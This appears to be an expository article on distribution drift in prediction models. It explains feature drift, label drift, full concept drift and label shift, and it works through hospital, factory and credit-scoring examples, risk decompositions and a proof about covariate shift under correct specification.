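# Feature drift, label drift and full concept drift: which changes in the data matter for prediction

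## Prediction models and the three kinds of drift

A prediction model is a rule for guessing something about a new case from available information. A lender uses an applicant's income and debts to guess whether the applicant will repay. A hospital uses a patient's age and test results to guess how long the patient will stay. In statistics and machine learning, a computer learns the rule from past cases for which the right answer is recorded.

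Textbook methods assume that past and new cases come from the same probability distribution, but often they don't. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from official statistics: populations age, new technology alters how economic quantities relate, a pandemic brings new regulations, and statistical offices revise their definitions and data collection methods. Researchers who study data streams call any such change concept drift, while those who compare one fixed training set with one fixed test set tend to call it dataset shift. Some drifts ruin a model and others do it no harm, depending largely on which part of the distribution changed. Researchers usually consider a change in the features alone the least worrying.

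### Fitting a model

Each case is a pair (x, y). The features x, which statisticians call covariates, are the information used to make the prediction and may be one number or thousands. The label y is the value to predict, a number in regression or a category in classification. The model is a function f that takes x and returns a prediction f(x), which in classification is typically a probability for each category. A loss function L(y, f(x)) measures how bad a prediction is. For numerical labels, a common choice is the squared error, (y − f(x))².

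Suppose a hospital wants to predict the length of a stay from age alone, and has records of three patients, aged 30, 50 and 70, who stayed 2, 3 and 4 days. A model that predicts 3 days for everybody has squared errors of 1, 0 and 1. Fitting, or training, a model means searching a set of candidate functions, called the model class, for the one with the smallest total loss on the recorded cases. Hornung and colleagues call this total the empirical risk. If the loss is squared error and the class contains only constant predictions, the best is 3 days, with an empirical risk of 2. If the class contains every straight line, the best is 0.5 + 0.05 × age, which passes through all three points and has an empirical risk of zero.

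The hospital already knows how long those three patients stayed, though. It wants good predictions for people who have not arrived yet, and for them the relevant quantity is the risk, the expected loss under a stated distribution:

R_P(f) = Σ P(x, y) L(y, f(x))

The sum runs over all combinations of features and label, and becomes an integral for continuous quantities. A function with a low empirical risk can still have a high risk, because it can overfit, which means following accidents of the training data that will not recur. The subscript P denotes the training distribution, which produces the cases used for fitting. Q denotes the deployment distribution, which produces the cases the model is used on. The same function can have very different risks under P and Q.

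### Splitting the distribution in two

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of features and label. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The feature distribution P(x) is the frequency of each combination of feature values. The conditional label distribution P(y|x) is the distribution of the label among cases with the same feature values. If half of a factory's output is product a, and 10% of the a's are defective, then defective a's make up 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of everything the factory makes.

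P(y|x) has to be a distribution rather than a single right answer for each x, because two patients with identical records may stay for different lengths of time. Some older definitions of drift treated what is to be learned as a function from features to labels. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, object that many applications do not work that way. They adopt the definition of a "concept" from Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, as the whole joint distribution, so any change in that distribution is concept drift.

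A model class is correctly specified if it contains the true P(y|x) or, when the model predicts only an average, the true average of y at each x. Otherwise it is misspecified. For example, if hospital stays lengthen with age, a class of models that predict the same stay for every patient is misspecified, and more patient records will not fix that. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, informally describe a misspecified model as too simple to express the target function. Hornung and colleagues also call a linear model misspecified after deleting a feature that influences the label. This case is less straightforward because deleting a feature changes x, and therefore the P(y|x) that the class has to contain.

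### The three kinds of drift

Hornung and colleagues sort drift by which of the two factors changes.

In pure feature drift, the feature distribution changes (Q(x) ≠ P(x)) but the conditional label distribution stays fixed (Q(y|x) = P(y|x)). For example, suppose a clinical study admits only patients below a certain age, and doctors then apply the resulting model to older people too. The mix of ages changes, but a given age and set of test results still imply the same prognosis. This holds because the study's organisers selected patients by age, which is one of the features. Among fifty-year-olds, admission to the study did not depend on how the illness would turn out.

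In his chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey describes a case where selection depends on the label. Somebody who estimates driving speeds from a fixed point on a motorway will see too many fast drivers, because fast cars pass the point more often. Since speed is the label and affects who gets into the sample, P(y|x) may differ between the sample and the road.

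In pure label drift, the conditional label distribution changes while the feature distribution P(x) stays fixed. Gama and colleagues imagine a reader who follows a stream of property news while looking for an apartment. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, and articles about holiday homes are not. Then the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, so the articles about holiday homes become relevant and the ones about dwelling houses stop being relevant. The same kinds of article keep arriving in the same proportions, so P(x) has not changed, but a filter fitted on the reader's old clicks now misclassifies nearly every article.

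Full concept drift changes both P(x) and P(y|x). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of card fraud, where shoppers spend differently in the holiday season while fraudsters change their tactics. The paper classifies the holiday spending as a change in P(y|x) and the new tactics as a change in P(x). By its own definitions the reverse seems more natural, because holiday shopping alters which transactions occur, and a new tactic alters how likely a given transaction is to be fraudulent. Each probably changes both distributions a little. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, remark that in practice the two often change together.

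Drift also varies in speed and pattern. Each of the three kinds can be abrupt, continuous or recurring, as with seasonal changes.

### The competing names

Papers use the terms for drift inconsistently. Bayram and colleagues collected the terms in use and found that "concept shift" can mean any change in P(y|x), a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed, or, in some papers, drift that happens suddenly.

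Pure feature drift is usually called covariate shift or virtual drift, but "virtual drift" has several meanings. According to Gama and colleagues, it originally meant an apparent drift caused by an incomplete representation of the data rather than a change in the world. Some later authors used it for a change in the data that alters the decision boundary (the line in feature space where a classifier's answer changes). Others used it for nearly the opposite, a change that leaves the target concept unaltered. Gama and colleagues first require that P(y|x) stay fixed, but at the end of the same list they define virtual drift for their survey as a change in P(x), without that condition. Recent papers still differ on this point. *What Changed?* (2026) keeps the condition, while *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) drops it and warns that its categories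 overlap.

The term "real drift" is used more consistently. Gama and colleagues use it for any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes, so it covers both pure label drift and full concept drift. However, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives "distributional shift" as another name for real drift, while *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) uses that phrase for all kinds of drift, including covariate shift.

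Webb and colleagues have the tidiest system. They call any change in P(x) covariate drift and any change in P(y|x) class drift, so one event can be both. They add the word "pure" when the other factor stays fixed. Their pure covariate drift is the same as pure feature drift, and their pure class drift is the same as pure label drift.

Webb and colleagues use "full-concept drift" differently from Hornung and colleagues. They mean that P(y|x) changes at every possible x, whether or not P(x) changes. When P(y|x) changes for only some feature values, they call it subconcept drift, as when criminals invent a new type of fraud and the older types continue unchanged. Suppose the factory now makes a second product, b. If both products become less prone to defects and the factory keeps making them in the same proportions, Webb and colleagues would call this a full-concept drift, and Hornung and colleagues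 would call it a pure label drift. If only a improves and the factory also starts making more of it, Hornung and colleagues would call this a full concept drift, and Webb and colleagues a subconcept drift. From here on, full concept drift means that both P(x) and P(y|x) change.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distribution | Conditional label distribution | Pure feature drift | Covariate shift, virtual drift, pure covariate drift |
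| Conditional label distribution | Feature distribution | Pure label drift | Pure class drift, actual drift, concept shift |
| Both | Neither | Full concept drift | Mixed drift; a form of real drift |
| Label frequencies | Feature distribution within each label | Label shift | Prior probability shift, target shift, global drift |

### Label shift is something else

The last row of the table needs more explanation, because label shift sounds like pure label drift and differs from it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define it as a change in the label frequencies P(y) while P(x|y), the distribution of features among cases with a given label, stays fixed. They have diagnosis in mind. A disease becomes more common, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before. The definition relies on splitting the joint distribution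 the other way round:

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y)

When the label causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming that the distribution of features for each label stays fixed. Webb and colleagues doubt that knowing the causal direction helps much, because in many real problems some features influence the label, others result from it, and others only share a cause with it.

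Their factory example shows the difference between label shift and pure label drift. The factory makes equal numbers of products a and b, and 10% of each are defective. The feature is the type of product, and the label is whether the item is defective. The factory then improves product a, and its defect rate falls to 5%. The defect rate of b stays at 10%, and the factory still makes equal numbers of each product.

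| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output that is a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Defect rate of a | 10% | 5% |
| Defect rate of b | 10% | 10% |
| Defective a's, as a share of all output | 5% | 2.5% |
| Defective b's, as a share of all output | 5% | 5% |
| Overall defect rate | 10% | 7.5% |
| Share of all defects that are a's | 1/2 | 1/3 |

P(x) is the same before and after, but P(y|x) has changed for product a, so this is pure label drift. It is not label shift, because product a's share of the defective items has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, and label shift would require that share to stay the same.

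The overall defect rate fell from 10% to 7.5%, so anyone who monitors only P(y) could easily mistake this change for label shift. If label shift had caused the same fall, product a would still account for half of the defects, and both products would now have a defect rate of 7.5%.

Webb and colleagues used the factory example to argue against an earlier definition of prior probability shift, which required P(x|y) to stay fixed. They found this requirement needlessly strong because it excludes what they considered a straightforward case of class drift. But they had already listed "prior probability shift" as a synonym for class drift. If the term instead means label shift, as it does in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), the requirement is not too strong, because it defines a different change from class drift.

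How does label shift fit among the three kinds of drift? Bayes' rule gives

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

If P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not, then P(y|x) changes at any x that can occur with different labels. In an epidemic, for instance, a patient with the same cough is more likely to have pneumonia. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that when classes overlap heavily, the most common class in some region of feature space can depend on how common the classes are overall. P(x) generally changes too, because it is a mixture of the labels' feature distributions and label shift alters the proportions of the mixture, so an ordinary label shift is a full concept drift.

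With two labels, there are exceptions at both extremes. If the features fully determine the label, label shift can't change P(y|x), so it is also pure feature drift. This happens in Gama and colleagues' news stream example when a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes while the reader's interests stay the same. If the features carry no information about the label, label shift leaves P(x) fixed, so it is also pure label drift. This happens in the imaginary version of the factory, with both products at 7.5%, because product type gives no information about defects before or after the change.

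Some published definitions contradict this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a paper on estimating how common each label is in new data, calls it sensible to assume that P(y|x) stays fixed under prior probability shift, because what it means to belong to a class has not changed. The meaning may well stay the same, but by Bayes' rule P(y|x) changes unless the classes never overlap. The paper on transportation networks defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) fixed. Since P(y) is the sum of P(x) P(y|x) over all x, it can then change only if P(x) does, so what the paper calls label shift is a case of pure feature drift.

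## What it means for a drift to harm prediction

Asking whether a drift matters can mean asking whether the model's error has changed, whether any model using the same features could now do better than the one in use, or whether another model from the same class could do better, so that refitting on new data would help. A drift can change the answer to one of these questions without changing the others.

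Much of the work on monitoring considers only the model's error. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, and that the distinction between covariate shift and label shift matters less. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful when the model's risk rises too far above its risk under the original distribution.

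By this standard, even an obvious drift can be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, describes four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, where five standard detectors easily distinguished new cases from old ones by their features, but accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm. That threshold comes from a statistical bound for 1,280 cases, however, and a smaller drop might well matter to a lender.

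The error is also a poor guide to whether a better model exists, as Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*. In one of their examples, a classifier separates points on a line with a cut-off. Every case at 0 is negative and every case at 1 is positive, so a cut-off at 1/2 makes no mistakes. Then a third of the labels at each point flip. The error rises from zero to one third, but no other rule does better.

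Conversely, a drift can make a better model possible without changing the current model's error, so monitoring the error alone would miss it. Suppose a quarter of the cases are negatives at −1, a quarter negatives at 0, a quarter positives at 0 and a quarter positives at 1. A cut-off at −1/2 gets the negatives at 0 wrong, and no cut-off can do better. Then the positives at 0 move to 1/2. The old cut-off still gets a quarter of the cases wrong (the paper gives one half, apparently a slip), but a cut-off at 1/4 would now get every case right.

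### Splitting the error on new cases

For squared error, the risk on new cases splits into three parts. Write f̂ for the fitted model, f_Q for the member of the model class with the lowest risk under the deployment distribution Q, and m(x) for the true average of y at x under Q. E_Q means the average over Q. Then

R_Q(f̂) = E_Q[Var(y|x)] + E_Q[(m(x) − f_Q(x))²] + [R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f_Q)]

The first term is noise, which is how much the label varies among cases with identical features. No model can remove it, but its size depends on which features are recorded. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) attributes irreducible error to both the design of the covariates and randomness in the labels.

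The second term is the class gap, the average squared distance between the truth and the best model in the class. It is zero if the class is correctly specified. The third is the fitting gap, the extra risk of the fitted model compared with that best model. A model can have a fitting gap because it was trained on too few cases, or because the best fit to the training distribution P is not the best fit to Q.

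The formula holds because predicting c at x gives an average squared error of Var(y|x) + (m(x) − c)². Setting c = f_Q(x) and averaging over x gives the first two terms, which together are the risk of the best model in the class. The fitting gap is the fitted model's risk minus the best model's risk.

Suppose patients aged 30, 50 and 70 now arrive at a hospital equally often and stay 2, 3 and 4 days on average, with a variance of 1 at each age. The hospital predicts 2.5 days for every patient, a value it fitted when its patients were younger.

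- The noise is 1.
- The best single prediction is now 3 days, so the class gap is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67.
- The fitted 2.5 differs from 3 by half a day, so the fitting gap is 0.25.

The total risk is about 1.92. Refitting the constant would reduce it by 0.25, and fitting a straight line in age would remove the 0.67 as well. To get the risk below 1, the hospital would need information about its patients other than their age.

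Under pure feature drift, Var(y|x) and m(x) stay the same at every x, but Q(x) weights them differently. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) similarly writes a classifier's error as an integral over x of P(x) times the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Moving cases from low-noise regions to high-noise ones therefore raises the error without any change in the model or in P(y|x). The best member of the class may also change, because it is the one with the lowest average error over Q(x). *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) likewise defines its best linear approximation under the feature distribution of the target population.

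Textbooks more often split the risk into noise, bias and variance. Bias and variance describe a learning method's average behavior over many possible training sets, whereas the fitting gap describes the one model in use. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the two splits as similar but not the same.

### A higher error from an optimal model

Suppose the hospital wants to predict whether a patient will stay longer than a week, and its only feature is the type of admission. Among planned admissions (group A), 5% of patients stay that long. Among emergency admissions (group B), 70% do. The best rule predicts a short stay for A and a long stay for B, and it is wrong for 5% of group A and 30% of group B.

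At first 80% of patients belong to group A and 20% to group B, so the error is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

Then the hospital moves most of its planned surgery to another site, and the proportions become 20% and 80%. Within each group, patients stay as long as before, so this is pure feature drift. The error is now

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

The error has risen two and a half times, but all of the increase is noise, because no rule that uses only the type of admission can get the error below 5% in group A or 30% in group B. If the hospital retrained on a million new patients, it would get the same rule.

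Raw error can also mislead when one model must serve several populations. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) compares raw error with regret, its name for the fitting gap. In the paper's example, one population always produces the value 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both populations, and its error is measured as squared error.

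| Prediction | Risk, constant population | Risk, noisy population | Regret, constant population | Regret, noisy population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Choosing the prediction with the smaller worst-case risk gives 0.6, which predicts the constant population poorly. The noisy population determines that choice, even though 0.25 of its risk is noise that neither prediction can avoid. Choosing by worst-case regret gives 0.3.

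Regret isn't always the better criterion, however. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case with three candidate models where minimising the worst regret means choosing a model with risks of 0.5 and 0.9 over one with risks of barely more than 0.5 and 0.4. They concede that the second model is arguably the right choice.

### The answer depends on the loss

The hospital's rule gives only yes or no. Suppose a second model gives the exact probabilities, 5% for group A and 70% for group B. A third gives inaccurate ones, 10% and 60%. With a threshold of 50%, both probability models make the same decisions as the original rule.

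Their losses differ if the hospital judges the probabilities themselves. Squared error treats the label as 1 for a long stay and 0 for a short one. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Loss | Exact model, old mix | Exact model, new mix | Extra loss of distorted model, old mix | Extra loss of distorted model, new mix |
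|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 10% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.080 | 0.178 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Log loss | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The exact model gets worse by every measure, but no other model with the same feature could beat it on any of them. Better probabilities would not reduce the distorted model's classification error, but they would reduce its squared error, and the drift has roughly doubled that possible reduction. The possible reduction in its log loss has hardly changed.

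The effect of drift also depends on the decision threshold. Suppose the hospital reserves a bed for a second week only if the chance of a long stay exceeds 65%. The distorted model would then reserve no beds for emergency patients, although their true chance is 70%. The more emergency patients there are, the more often it makes this mistake. However, a change in P(y|x) that moves no patient's probability across the threshold can leave every decision unchanged.

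One can always define the class gap and the fitting gap as differences between risks, but for losses other than squared error they need not equal an average squared distance. Bias and variance are harder to extend to other losses. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) limits the additive bias-variance formula to squared loss, and *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that neither classification error nor cross-entropy has such a clean decomposition.

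*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses a version of the bias-variance decomposition for classification error, but it needs extra coefficients that can be negative. If a method usually gives the wrong answer at some x, variation between training sets can reduce the error there, because some of the fitted models will be right by accident.

### Discrimination and calibration

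Medical researchers have studied this problem under the name "case mix", which means the mix of patients that a clinic sees. They usually judge a model for a yes-or-no outcome by its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A model has good calibration if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome.

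The exact model for the hospital stays perfectly calibrated when the patient mix changes, since its predicted probabilities of 5% and 70% are still correct. But its AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.71 because most patients are now emergency admissions with the same score, and the model can't rank them against each other.

This agrees with the general result in van Amsterdam's *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024). Calibration depends on P(y|x), and discrimination depends on P(x|y). When a model predicts a future outcome from its causes, as in much prognosis, a new case mix often changes P(x) but not P(y|x), so calibration stays the same and discrimination generally changes. Diagnosis often means predicting a disease from the symptoms it causes. A new case mix is then a label shift, which does not change P(x|y), so discrimination stays the same but calibration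 changes.

The claim about calibration requires a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model gives every patient an 18% chance of staying longer than a week. It is perfectly calibrated in the old mix, where exactly 18% of patients stay that long, but not in the new mix, where 57% do. Van Amsterdam's theorem avoids this problem by requiring the predicted probability to be correct at every x and the training data to cover all the feature values that occur later. A model can pass an ordinary calibration check without meeting either requirement.

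Van Amsterdam tested the other half of the result on published validations of cardiovascular prediction models. The relative change in AUC between the original study and later ones had about 8.2 times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and the review had no usable figures on calibration. Real diagnostic models also use both symptoms and causes, such as age, as predictors.

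The property that matters depends on how the prediction is used. An emergency department deciding whom to see first needs a good ranking, while a doctor weighing a heart drug's benefit against its side effects needs a correct probability. The hospital's exact model still gives the doctor the correct probability for each patient, so van Amsterdam warns against treating a fall in a prognostic model's AUC as a reason to refit it. The emergency department's ranking is worse than before, but refitting won't improve it.

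*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes the model-based c-statistic, which is the c-statistic expected in a new population if the model were correct. Clinical researchers can compare it with the observed c-statistic to distinguish a harder mix of patients from a worse model. If the observed value is lower, the model fits poorly in that population. In the hospital example, both values are 0.71, so the whole fall in the c-statistic comes from the case mix.

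*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, attributes the difference between the ordinary and the model-based c-statistic to case mix. That makes sense if the ordinary value comes from the original population, but if both values come from the new population, the difference measures poor fit.

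### Retraining, new features and warnings

Retraining makes sense if another model of the same class would do enough better to make closing the fitting gap worthwhile. A rise in error doesn't always show this. Hinder and colleagues prove that, for a learning method that finds the best model in its class given enough data, a rise in error and a gain from retraining occur together if the lowest achievable loss in the class stays constant. If that loss rises, as in the hospital example, the error can rise even though retraining wouldn't help. If it falls, as when the positives moved from 0 to 1/2, retraining can help even though the error hasn't risen.

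Hornung and colleagues advise people who care mainly about prediction to monitor error rates rather than the data distribution, because the distribution can change a lot without much effect on performance. This is sensible for deciding when to investigate, but the error rate isn't enough to decide whether to retrain. A more direct test is to fit the same kind of model to some of the new cases and compare it with the old model on the rest. With few new cases, the refitted model may perform worse simply because its own fitting gap is large.

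The remedy for a class gap is a more flexible class, and for noise it is new features. Chen and colleagues recommend the same remedies when a model is less accurate for some groups of people than for others. To decide what else to measure, they suggest looking for clusters of cases in which the groups' error rates differ widely. In the hospital, suppose a severity score divides the emergency patients into halves, and 95% of the more severe half and 45% of the less severe half stay longer than a week. Predicting short stays for the less severe half cuts the error among emergency patients from 30% to 25%, and the overall error from 25% to 21%.

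Whether to warn users depends on the error, whatever its cause. A ward manager who plans beds around a 10% error rate needs to know that it is now 25%, even if no better model exists. An average may also hide differences between groups. The error rate for emergency patients was 30% all along. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their expected errors unless it has more information or predicts less well than it could.

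Finding out whether one model beats another is much easier than finding out whether a better one is possible. Chen and colleagues point out that noise is difficult to estimate when the features are continuous or numerous, and that estimates are not guaranteed to converge without further assumptions about the data. But noise is the same for every model tested on the same population, so subtracting one model's risk from another's cancels it.

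## Why feature drift is thought the least harmful

Hornung and colleagues report that the concept drift literature typically treats pure feature drift as the least worrying kind, because a prediction model learns P(y|x), which pure feature drift does not change. The error can still rise, as it did from 10% to 25% in the hospital example. The view is defensible in the sense that feature drift gives no other model with the same features an advantage over the one in use.

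### The argument, premise by premise

The argument needs five premises:

1. The model learns P(y|x).
2. P(y|x) is the same for the new cases as for the old ones.
3. The model class contains the true P(y|x).
4. The training data determine P(y|x) wherever the new cases fall.
5. There are enough training cases to estimate it accurately.

If all five hold, the old model remains the right one, and refitting it on new cases would return nearly the same function.

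Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, distinguishes classifiers that model P(y|x) directly from those that model P(x|y), the distribution of features within each class, and then apply Bayes' rule. He makes the argument only for the direct kind. Linear discriminant analysis, unlike logistic regression, is indirect, and it assumes that the features in each class follow a normal distribution. Suppose that assumption is true of a hospital's patients, but a study admits nobody over 60. The ages in each class are then cut off at 60 and no longer normal, so the method will get P(y|x) somewhat wrong even though the age limit did not change P(y|x).

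By definition, pure feature drift leaves P(y|x) unchanged. Whether a real change is pure depends partly on whether the records leave out something that affects the label. The third premise is that the model is correctly specified.

The fourth premise can hold even when some new cases are unlike any in the training data. If length of stay really increases linearly with age, patients aged 30 to 70 determine the line, and the line gives a prediction for a patient of 90. If every training patient were 50, any line through the average stay at that age would fit equally well. How far beyond the training data a model can predict therefore depends on the model class. Hornung and colleagues give linear regression as their main example of a model that can represent P(y|x) beyond the training range, provided that it includes all the influential features and their true effects are linear.

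### How researchers have put the view

The best-known statements of this view come from work on classification. In *The Impact of Changing Populations on Classifier Performance*, Kelly, Hand and Adams (1999) listed P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) as things that might change, but not P(x). Webb and colleagues report that Kelly et al. considered P(y|x) the most important, because when it changes the model must be updated to stay accurate.

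Gama and colleagues write that, for prediction, only changes that affect the decision require adaptation. In their illustration of the types of drift, only real drift moves the decision boundary and makes the old model obsolete. This is true of the best possible boundary, but it applies to the boundary of the model in use only if the two coincide, which requires the last three premises.

Tsymbal objected in 2004 that changes in P(x) matter too. According to Webb and colleagues' summary, he argued that when some type of case becomes more frequent, classifying it accurately may become more important. A model that is exactly right everywhere needs no correction when this happens, but a fitted model is always slightly off, and more so for some cases than for others. The distorted hospital model, which gave emergency patients a 60% chance of a long stay instead of 70%, lost more in squared error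 as emergencies became more common.

In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) chose not to distinguish real from virtual drift. She took virtual drift to mean a change in P(x|y), and argued that the distinction is not essential in practice because P(y|x) depends on P(x|y) by Bayes' rule. This is a good reason to suspect that P(y|x) has changed whenever the distribution of features within a class has, but it does not show that a change in P(x) matters when P(y|x) has stayed fixed. Žliobaitė later co-wrote the survey by Gama and colleagues, which does use the distinction.

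### Five years of bank loans

The 1999 paper followed Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Tackling change and uncertainty in credit scoring* (1998), which Hand supervised. Kelly studied 92,258 personal loans that a British bank granted between January 1993 and November 1997. A scorecard, a lender's model for predicting default, used 17 yes-or-no features of each loan, several of which drifted. Until 1995, 94% of customers repaid by direct debit, and afterwards more than 99% did. The share of customers with a cheque guarantee card fell steadily, while the share borrowing to pay off other debts rose.

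Kelly reasoned that if these changes did not affect the probability of default given the features, the scorecards would perform as well as before. Taken literally, this is too strong, as the hospital example showed. But the ranking of models should stay the same, and an old scorecard should do about as well as a new one.

Kelly fitted four scorecards, one on each year's loans from 1993 to 1996, and tested them month by month on later loans. He measured their performance with the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one. The coefficient varied between 0.30 and 0.59, in an industry where a gain of 0.02 could justify a new scorecard. But the four scorecards' performance rose and fell together, and Kelly found only slight deterioration, with the newer scorecards not consistently beating the older ones.

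This is roughly what the argument predicts, but the loans are an imperfect test of it. Bad loans made up 6.4% of the data used to build the 1993 scorecard and 11.7% of that used for the 1995 one, and drifting features alone may not explain the rise. Customers with the most recent loans also had less time to default. The Gini coefficient depends only on how a model ranks customers, so it would not have shown that the old probabilities were too low if everybody's risk had doubled.

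Hand later used the same loans as an example of harm from drift. He plotted the rising misclassification rate of a classifier built just before the period, and reasoned that the customers must have changed, since the classifier's coefficients had not. He was right, but Kelly's comparison suggests that a newer classifier would have done little better.

Hand also gives the theoretical argument, using the example of a classifier built in one clinic and used in another. If the features include every predictor of the class, and the model can represent the true relationship between the features and the class, then differences between the clinics in the distribution of the features alone do no harm. He adds that only "a brave person" would confidently assert both conditions.

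### Why one set of parameters is best everywhere

The core of the argument is a short proof, which Feng and Tian (2024) present in *Lecture 3*, slides from a course on transfer learning. They credit the first analysis to Shimodaira (2000).

Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to label y at x. For a logistic regression, θ is the list of coefficients. If the model is correctly specified, some value θ* gives the true P(y|x). The loss is −log p_θ(y|x), called the log loss. Choosing the θ with the smallest total log loss on the training cases is called maximum likelihood, because this θ makes the recorded labels most probable.

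The proof uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over the possible labels. The divergence is the extra log loss to expect from predicting q when the truth is p. For an emergency patient, whose true chance of a long stay is 70%, a prediction of 60% costs

0.7 × log(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.022

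For a planned admission, with a true chance of 5% and a prediction of 10%, the cost is about 0.017.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Therefore

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0

So KL(p‖q) is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q and p are the same distribution.

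Now compare the risk of any θ with the risk of θ* under the deployment distribution Q. At each x the difference in expected log loss is a divergence, and the total difference is the average of these over the new cases:

R_Q(θ) − R_Q(θ*) = Σ Q(x) KL(p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0

The dot stands for all the labels at a given x. The feature distribution Q(x) appears only as weights on terms that are never negative and are all zero when θ = θ*, so no choice of weights can make another θ better than θ*. The same holds for P(x). The parameters that are best for the training distribution are therefore also best for every other feature distribution.

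In the hospital, the distorted model's extra log loss is the average of 0.017 and 0.022, weighted by the mix of patients. A different mix changes the extra loss, but the distorted model does worse with any mix.

The same reasoning works for squared error if the model class contains the true average m(x), which is the best prediction at every x.

This argument requires the model class to be correctly specified. If no member of the class makes the divergence zero at every x, the best member has errors at some x but avoids larger ones elsewhere, and which member is best depends on the weights Q(x).

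The proof also doesn't show that θ* is the only minimiser of the training risk. If another θ gives the same predictions for every case that could occur in training, both have the same training risk, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. Feng and Tian therefore also require good "curvature": the training risk must rise clearly in every direction away from θ*. This is the mathematical form of the premise that the training data determine P(y|x).

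### What drift costs when data are limited

With unlimited training data and good curvature, maximum likelihood finds θ* and feature drift leaves no excess risk. When data are limited, the estimate misses θ* slightly, and the resulting excess risk depends on where the new cases fall. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) worked out its size in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*.

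They consider a model with d parameters, fitted on n training cases by ordinary maximum likelihood, with no information about the new cases. Under their conditions, and once n is large enough, the excess risk on the new cases is with high probability at most of the order of

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

apart from a logarithmic factor. S stands for source, the training distribution, and T for target, the deployment distribution. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

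I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. They describe how steeply the expected log loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their true values, with I_S averaged over the training cases and I_T over the new cases. Where the training loss curves steeply, a small error in the parameters makes the fit noticeably worse, so the data determine the parameters precisely. The inverse, I_S⁻¹, therefore measures how uncertain the estimates are. I_T measures how much a given error in the parameters increases the loss on the new cases.

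The trace of the product multiplies the uncertainty in each parameter by how much an error in that parameter harms prediction, and adds up the results. Suppose a hospital fits a straight line to the length of stay of patients aged 45 to 55. It learns the average stay at 50 precisely, but it learns the slope poorly because the ages hardly differ. The error in the slope barely affects predictions for new patients of the same ages, but it greatly affects predictions for patients of 80. Without drift, the two matrices are equal and the product is the identity matrix, so the trace is d, the number of parameters. The excess risk is then of the order of d divided by the number of cases. I_T also makes Tsymbal's objection precise, because it depends on which cases have become common.

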